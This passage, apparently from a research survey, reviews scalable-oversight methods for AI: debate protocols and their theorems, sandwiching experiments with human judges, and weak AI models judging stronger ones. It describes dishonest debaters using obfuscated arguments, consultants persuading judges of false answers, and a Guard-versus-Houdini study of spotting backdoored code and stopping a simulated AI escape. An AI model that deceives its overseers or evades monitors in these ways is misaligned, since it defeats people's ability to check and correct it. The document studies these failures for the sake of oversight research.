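If Bob picks a step at random, the judge will find it correct 99 times out of 100. Checking ten different steps gives a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and a 90% chance takes 90 checks. If instead Alice's proof is sound and Bob is the dishonest one, he can make the same complaint, that some step must be wrong but he doesn't know which. If the judge initially thinks a flawed proof and a sound one equally likely, finding ten correct steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 47%.

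Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime. A quick test can show this without finding any of the number's factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can choose a number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one was false could use this ability to find the factors, which are extremely hard to compute.

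A judge might see through this particular argument, because it replaces an easy question with a much harder one. More worryingly, Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they could not see how to tell these arguments from honest ones. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then assumes that the claim is true and repeats the process. A debater with a wrong answer soon has many plausible false claims that make the answer easy to defend.

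Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. An expert with tacit knowledge may be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to argue for it in steps that a layperson can check. A debater that has to replace intuition with explicit steps may give an argument that does not match how it reached the answer, and may not know where that argument is weak.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that it has the resources to verify. In the theoretical model, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, in which one party supplies a proof of manageable length and a judge who may use random choices checks it. They described two kinds of argument that might still be safe, those short enough for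 a debater to find a single flaw and those robust enough to fail only if they contain many. Later protocols develop both possibilities.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed the first possibility in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the work with the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives an AI system a plan, written in ordinary language, to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest statistically. Carrying out the plan takes many human judgments about what counts as a clear flaw.

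In the debate, Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including a prediction of what a human expert would say wherever the plan calls for a judgment. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge examines only that step. Alice wins if it is right; otherwise, Bob wins.

The honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than the task itself takes (at most a logarithmic factor more), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. Both guarantees require that the task break down into steps people can judge, and that the full list of steps be short enough for Alice to write out. In a 100-step proof, for example, Bob can then predict the judge's verdict on each step and name the wrong one. Obfuscation is not a problem here because every step is easy to judge.

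One version of the protocol allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Alice predicts the probability that a person would say yes, and she and Bob use a joint coin-flipping procedure to draw an answer with that probability. If Bob thinks the probability is wrong, he can challenge it, and the judge then collects several human answers to check whether it is close enough.

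The 2023 paper also describes the protocol as a two-player game in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the original debate paper mentioned a zero-sum game without analysing it, and that the 2023 paper created a game only for analysis and training. It aims to study how superintelligent debaters would behave in the game that a debate system itself creates.

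A more practical difficulty is that an AI system may reach its answers by shortcuts that people cannot follow. It may have learned a rule of thumb from an enormous amount of training data, while an argument for the same answer in steps that people can judge would be far too long to write out. Alice could summarize this argument and expand only the step that Bob challenges. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob may know that one of the summarized steps is wrong without knowing which.

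*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible defence. If Alice claims that she can tell whether a huge number has a factor in a given range, Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He already knows its factors, so he can expose a false claim. This works only if the copy cannot tell Bob's question from a real one. The post also describes a cryptographic problem for which such questions are too hard to build, so the defence cannot work in general.

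### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, pursues the second possibility, a robust argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem that the protocol addresses as unequal effort, in which a dishonest debater uses a strategy that takes little effort but forces an honest opponent to work hard. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for questions that people or models can split into subquestions in a sufficiently stable way. Roughly, a split is stable if a few wrong answers to subquestions do not change the answer to the whole question.

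Suppose the company's research plan claims its training change will not make the model more deceptive. The argument is stable if it rests on twelve separate experiments, most of which point the same way, because one bad experiment won't overturn the conclusion. If it rests instead on a chain of twelve inferences that all have to hold, one mistake is enough to invalidate the argument.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that, for stable questions, debaters trained to maximise their expected win rates should reach an equilibrium in which they are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. But this guarantee is an average over many questions, so an evaluator deciding whether to approve one important plan cannot rule out that it is an exception. Nor is any single honest strategy certain to win. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has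 one that beats it, but finding it may depend in a complicated way on what she is doing.

### The instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol for the same class of questions that removes both limitations. The debaters first agree on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes through these steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true.
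2. Bob calculates how sensitive the combined result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the claim that is left. Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

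Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the result, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. The protocol lets him object that such an argument is too sensitive.

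The exact measure is fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues define a sensitive block as any set of subclaims for which reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the combined result. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

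If Alice's main answer is wrong, her wrong answers to subclaims form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the result. That block has a weight of at least 1. If the total weight is at most the agreed limit *ρ*, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a subclaim that she got wrong. The same reasoning applies at each of the *d* levels, so the chance of catching her in one run is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*.

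With a limit of 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds however Alice distributes her false answers, so it doesn't depend on independent errors, which give voting among models much of its value. Each completed run ends with a human judgment, so repetition takes human time as well as computing.

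The 100-step proof has a sensitivity of 100, since any single wrong step reverses the conclusion. If the limit is 100, Bob can do no better than pick a step at random. If the limit is lower, Alice loses even when her proof is sound. To win, she would have to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one. This is a drawback because important safety arguments may also depend on every step being correct.

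For questions that meet the condition, the guarantee is stronger than before, because it covers each individual question and makes following the protocol honestly the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. An honest Alice must be able to find a sufficiently stable way to split the question, and must be able to answer the subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that for a given question, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use substantially fewer queries. An improvement would therefore require some knowledge of how people reach their judgments. Proofs about computer programs sometimes use the judge's code this way, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods would work on a person.

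### Can debaters learn what the judge would accept?

The honest debater has a winning strategy in all of these protocols, but training may not find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that research has concentrated on checking a trained system's answers and has largely ignored how a system learns to give the right ones.

They also doubt that worst-case computing power correctly describes the advantage of advanced AI. Even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If so, a theory of debate should measure how many mistakes the debaters make before they learn what the judge would accept. Barnes and Christiano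 had already suggested that a model can reach conclusions by generalising from data as well as by reasoning in steps, and that debate deals mainly with reasoning.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, one of two debaters predicts the answer to a question, and then both exchange arguments. They see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. At first they know only that the judge belongs to a certain set of possible judges. For each such set, the researchers define the debate learning dimension as the smallest limit on wrong predictions that cooperating debaters can guarantee without making random choices. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but both are trying to find the right answer.

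They show that cooperating debaters can do better than opposing ones. In their example, the same question keeps coming up, and the judge's verdict reveals the right answer whatever the debaters say. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while an opposing pair is wrong half the time.

The example shows that scoring opposing debaters on the worst possible series of questions does not guarantee that they learn, but not that opposition prevents learning. The opposing debater who makes the predictions guesses at random every time and never learns from the verdicts. This counts as optimal only because its score reflects the worst possible series, and it would have done just as badly on a different one. A debater that remembered the first verdict would be equally optimal by this standard and would make at most one mistake.

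Lechner and colleagues' result about errors by the judge is more troubling. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 100 wrong labels add roughly 100 mistakes in the long run. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the debate learning dimension. They prove that some sets of judges are this bad and that, up to a constant factor, no set has to be worse. In a separate example, the judge is wrong about a third of the time, which is enough to make the verdicts uninformative, so the debaters are wrong half the time.

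The model is also idealised. It counts mistakes but not computing time, so it does not address the imbalance that makes obfuscated arguments effective. It still assumes the worst possible series of questions, although the argument about AlphaFold suggests that the cases a system meets may be easier. For now, it supplements the complexity results rather than replacing them. A usable protocol would need honest strategies that training can find and that debaters can carry out with the computing time they have.

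### What the theorems leave to experiment

The protocol theorems show that a debate can reach the answer that people would reach if they could judge every relevant step. They define the human verdict at the bottom of the debate tree as correct. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, an honest debater who follows the protocol perfectly will lose debates that depend on it. No proof about the rules can show how often this happens, so researchers have to test it with people.

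Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. If one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other may be unable to convince the judge otherwise. They suggested using several judges, selecting people who judge well, or training judges, but did not test these remedies.

It is also uncertain whether people can check small steps in a subject they don't understand. In one example, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long narrows to a few statements in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The judge doesn't know what a "forgetful functor" or a "left adjoint" is. But if both debaters agree that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, she can conclude that that functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example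 to leave readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and a judge who can follow three statements at a time might lose track of a debate with a hundred.

Some questions also require a judge to weigh many pieces of evidence together. Adding the 1,024 numbers is the easiest case, because everyone agrees on how to add. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether following one line of argument gives the right result when the evidence combines in a less simple way. An evaluator deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another has no such agreed rule.

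Debates about probabilities can also require the judge to be very confident. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence enough to make honest probabilities the best choice. But a long argument divides a large disagreement into many small ones. In two honest arguments that they partly wrote out, the biggest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

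## What sandwiching experiments with human judges show

The theorems about debate assume that people judge the last small step correctly. To find out how often they do, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer but somebody else can. Somebody has to know the answers to score the judges, and help from an AI system would make no difference if the judges already knew them.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets both conditions because the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who score the result. Bowman and colleagues developed the proposal in detail and were the first to test it.

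### How sandwiching works

Suppose a language model has learned a lot of tax law, along with outdated guides and bad advice from internet forums. It often gives wrong answers when simply asked a question, but a little extra training by tax lawyers would make it reliable. Bowman and colleagues call such a model capable but misaligned.

In the experiment, people who know no tax law try to make the model give reliable tax advice. They can question the model, retrain it, have it criticise its own answers, or set up a debate between two copies of it. They may not consult a tax lawyer or read anything tax lawyers have written. They keep trying until they are convinced the advice is good. Tax lawyers then compare this advice with that of a model trained under their own supervision.

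Bowman and colleagues call the non-experts' repeated attempts the inner loop. In the outer loop, the researchers use the lawyers' verdict to improve the method, then run the experiment again. They stop when they can say whether any method of this kind works for the task. If none does, they must also be able to say how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures would cause. The long-term aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt, on many tasks, without an expert to check the result.

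The non-experts therefore have to get good answers out of the model and recognise when they can rely on them. The evaluator with the research plan needs both skills, because she must approve or reject the plan before anyone can tell her whether she was right.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. First, their participants could chat with the model but could not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success in the full design, because developers could train the model further on the answers people obtain by chatting. Second, the researchers used an existing answer key instead of experts, so they could not measure how well the model would have done under the best expert supervision.

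The two tasks were the specialised exam questions and the five-minute story questions described earlier. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task and analysed the results of four. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

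| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result. They also beat their own unaided scores, by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the stories. Bowman and colleagues report the largest gain, 36 points, when comparing confidence-weighted votes on the stories with and without the model. Without the model, voting barely raised scores on the stories, probably because four people who had each skimmed a story for five minutes had little information to combine.

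Bowman and colleagues excluded two people who had beaten the model's best score without help. One answered 84% of the exam questions correctly, and the other 89% of the story questions. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them was reasonable, because someone who outperforms the model cannot serve as the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment, but it also makes it harder to see cases in which the model fails to help. With both included, the average unaided score would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories.

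Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could notice which ways of questioning the model worked. They probably learned little about the subjects, since their scores improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. But the feedback removed one of the hardest parts of the original task, deciding without an answer key when a method is reliable enough.

The participants found several ways to check the model's answers. On the exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One wrote that this kept them from being primed to believe false answers. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between, to see whether the answers stayed consistent. On the stories, they asked for quotations and then looked for them in the text. They found the model less helpful with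 questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was.

Even with these techniques, participants could not reliably tell when they were right. On 84 of the exam questions, the four-person vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but about 16 of those answers were wrong. On the stories, 88% of the most confident answers were right. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. Bowman and colleagues do not think simply chatting with a model is good enough for high-stakes decisions. Their experiment showed that non-experts and a model can do better together than either does alone, but it did not test decomposition or debate.

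### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) begins its review of this work with two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues, who took their questions from the same collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues used. They tested one-turn debates and then two-turn debates, and neither format made people more accurate.

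Results improved when debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy in this set-up, and judges were more accurate after debates. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point out evidence that the other debater obscures.

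Carro and colleagues also describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which AI models debated a text hidden from human judges, and the debate helped the judges substantially. Judges did better still when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill in arguing helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong one.

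Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how often the consultant is wrong. In these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything it says is right half the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%, and debate would have to beat that to be worth using. An even split makes sense for a supervisor who has no reason to trust the system, but it is a poor guide to how debate compares with an adviser that is usually right.

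Hiding a text from the judge also creates only one of the handicaps described earlier, a lack of information. Carro and colleagues cite *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) for the view that superhuman systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as factual knowledge. Ideally, the debaters in an experiment would exceed the judge in several of these ways.

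*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists further limits. Its judges began with no strong opinion on the questions, so the experiment did not test how debate works on people who have already made up their minds. Debate might also work differently on political or ethical questions, or on questions that draw on a large body of scientific knowledge. On some questions, both debaters' best strategy might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in stalemate.

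### Judges who start with a belief

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which many people do have opinions. They chose contested claims that reliable sources could settle. According to Carro and colleagues, the experiment divided judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but by less than Carro and colleagues later found.

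Carro and colleagues wanted to study people with weaker beliefs about less familiar subjects. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and black hole imaging, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

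Carro and colleagues recruited 507 native English speakers through an online platform. Each person first answered a general question, such as whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs on these general questions roughly equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The participants agreed not to look anything up.

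Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had to defend its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. The protocols with mathematical guarantees require claims to be split into subclaims. These debates were free-form and had no such requirement, so the guarantees do not cover them. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this looser format.

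The table gives the share of people who chose the true statement out of two, before and after a debate or consultancy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People in the last two groups went on to discuss the debate, but their scores are from before that discussion.

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
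| Debate before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate before a discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

### How much the debates helped

The main result comes from the 92 people in the second row, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. A result at least this lopsided would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests in the study).

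But this group started almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin at the end, their score would have been at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The group started low partly because Carro and colleagues wrote false statements that sounded plausible and fitted the false general belief. People with that belief chose the true statement only 20% of the time before the debate. The other groups also contained such people, but none started as low, so some of the 16-point gain may reflect an unlucky start.

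The last two groups in the table read the same kind of debate as the main group and answered again before discussing it. Their scores rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. With this many people, the final score is clearly above guessing. The combined gain of about ten points is a more cautious estimate of the effect of debate than the 16 points in the main result.

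Consultancy did not improve accuracy. People changed their minds more often than in the main debate group, but 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, as we would expect if a skilled advocate can persuade people of either statement. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in the main debate group.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not. This is weaker than showing that debate is better than consultancy, and they report no direct test of that difference for human judges. A rough test using their figures favours debate but does not settle the question. The final scores were 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, and with groups of this size a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, which gives a p-value of about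 0.03, but that is before any correction for multiple tests, and the comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups started ten points apart.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker still. People in the third row might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which did not differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues take the score as a sign that the benefit transfers, because it is almost the same as that of people who answered the question they had just read about. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and almost none.

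Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, who beat the model they were using, these judges did far worse than AI models working alone. Five commercial models, used as judges elsewhere in the study, answered 84% to 93% of the same questions correctly without reading a debate or being told what to believe. People would have done better by copying any of these models than by relying on the debates. A supervisor who cannot trust a model does not have that option, and Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to argue for the false statement every time. Even so, the debates gave people only a small part of the information the models seemed to have.

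### Votes and discussion

Voting produced the highest accuracy with human judges. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combined their individual answers. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, but the difference after the debate was only two groups (47 versus 45), which is too small to favour either method.

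The improvement from voting is about what we would expect from three independent judges. If each is right with probability *p*, a majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The 324 people who answered after a debate were right 58.6% of the time, which gives an expected majority accuracy of about 63%. Voting helps only when the average judge is right more than half the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority is right about 35% of the time.

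In groups where most members started with the wrong general belief, the accuracy of the weighted vote rose from 19% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. In the other groups it rose from 72% to 86%. Half the groups had a majority with the right general belief, so the overall accuracy of 65.3% would be lower in a population with more misconceptions.

Talking about the debate did not help. In one condition, two to four people and a neutral coordinator discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

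Judges' confidence helped somewhat to identify the more accurate judgments. Carro and colleagues pooled people from the main debate condition and the human discussion groups, who were right 61.3% of the time. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74%. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and just 28% of judgments met that cut-off. An evaluator might use such a cut-off to decide which verdicts need a second look, but would first need evidence that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy under the method she is using, since consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

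### From expert level to beyond it

Every study in this section scores judges against answers that somebody already knows. Sandwiching can show that non-experts with the right help reach answers that experts would accept, but it cannot directly show that the same help works on questions beyond the experts' competence.

Bowman and colleagues think this problem can be overcome. If a method works at the first attempt on many tasks, and keeps working as models become more capable, they think it is likely to work on systems that outperform every expert in at least some important ways. This inference is reasonable, because there is no obvious reason for a method that uses none of the experts' knowledge to fail just as the model overtakes them.

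Researchers can test part of the inference by giving the same method to judges who know different amounts. If the method makes up for what a judge doesn't know, weaker and stronger judges should finish with similar scores. In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people with the right general belief and from 20% to 44% among those with the wrong one. The gap shrank from 42 points to 26, so prior beliefs still mattered a great deal. This evidence is only suggestive because each group had fewer than 50 people and the groups differed in one belief rather than in general ability.

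The inference also depends on the assumption that what judges lack on questions beyond expert level resembles what they lack on questions below it. In the experiments so far, judges have mostly lacked facts that someone had already written down, in a story, a textbook or a NASA announcement. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard only because the content is unfamiliar, and that they involve no long chains of reasoning. The case of a judge who has the facts but cannot follow the argument therefore remains untested.

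The experts' answers may also be wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A specialist might dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ.

Experts make mistakes too. Some of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI systems, turned out to contain errors. Most questions in mathematics have a definite answer, so answer keys in less exact fields may be no more reliable.

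Errors in the answer key matter more as judges improve. Suppose a test has two options per question and the key is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the judge's mistakes. A judge who is right 60% of the time disagrees with the key on 42% of questions, and the key is wrong in about one in seven of those cases. A judge who is right 95% of the time disagrees with it on only 14% of questions, but the key is wrong in about two thirds of those. A judge who is always right scores 90%, while one whose only mistakes are the key's scores 100%. Researchers who used these scores to choose between oversight methods would therefore prefer the one that reproduced the experts' errors.

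## What happens when a weaker AI model is the judge

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weak AI model as the judge and a stronger one as the debater or consultant. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. With an AI judge, researchers can ask thousands of questions, change one rule at a time, and widen or narrow the gap between the two models by swapping the judge. They can also train the debaters, which takes a very large number of verdicts.

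This substitution assumes that a weak model's relation to a strong one is roughly like a person's relation to an AI system that outperforms her. But two language models usually learn from similar data by similar methods, so the weak one may follow the strong one's arguments more easily than a person would, and may also miss the same mistakes as the strong one. However, AI companies may well use each model to supervise the training of the next. If they do, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI judge is no longer a stand-in for a person, and these experiments test something close to how models would actually be supervised.

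### Debate compared with simpler methods

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), from a team at Google DeepMind, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Some questions concerned a text hidden from the judge, as in the earlier experiments with people. For the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

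Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. Judges were even more accurate when they could read the text themselves.

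When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. The team suspected that developers had trained these models to answer questions rather than judge arguments, so a little training in judging might help.

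The team also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On text questions with nothing hidden, this answer was right 84% of the time. The judges found the consultant about as convincing when this answer was wrong as when it was right, so a developer who trained a model on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

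### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap between the two models grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to evade it. Each model gets a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

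*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a general rating taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In their model, a system's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps. The slope differs between games and between roles, so a 400-point gap in general rating may correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

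They also consider oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a killer hidden among the players | 13.5% |
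| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the judge's estimated success rate in debate is less than two percentage points better than a coin toss. Debate still has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, while a Guard who plays at random almost never wins the other games. As the gap grows beyond 400 points, success rates generally fall further, and the rate in debate approaches 50%.

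The slopes are more encouraging for debate. On the main set of questions, judges improved with general ability, while stronger debaters were no better at winning when they argued for the wrong answer. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

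Whether extra steps help depends on how much the game favours the Guard. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two 200-point steps, each has a 76% chance, so both succeed about 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed about 6% of the time.

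The table's percentages are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to the results of simple games. The models were also told to play roles. In Wargames, for example, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The figures therefore poorly predict whether people will keep control of a real system, but they show that a chain of trusted models can be less reliable than any model in it.

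### When a critic helps the judge

A capability gap between debater and judge is not enough to make debate useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. They tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules. In each debate, a model called the proposer writes a solution, and a critic then decides whether to agree with it and explains why. After some rebuttals, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

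Judges were scored by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of rejected solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for correct solutions, which penalises a judge that accepts everything. In one pairing, such a judge would have an accuracy of 60.8% because most solutions were correct, but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

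Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference on the other two. The 7-point figure comes from a rerun in which a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain on one pairing from 14 points. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. This matters for training because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that led to it.

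Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and when the judge checks the critic's objection instead of merely repeating it. For example, if the critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge checks by working through what the program does with an empty list.

In the three successful pairings, both conditions held. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For one of these judges, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates. Five pairings are very few, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions always held or failed together, so we cannot tell from these results whether both are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so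 general ability might explain the difference.

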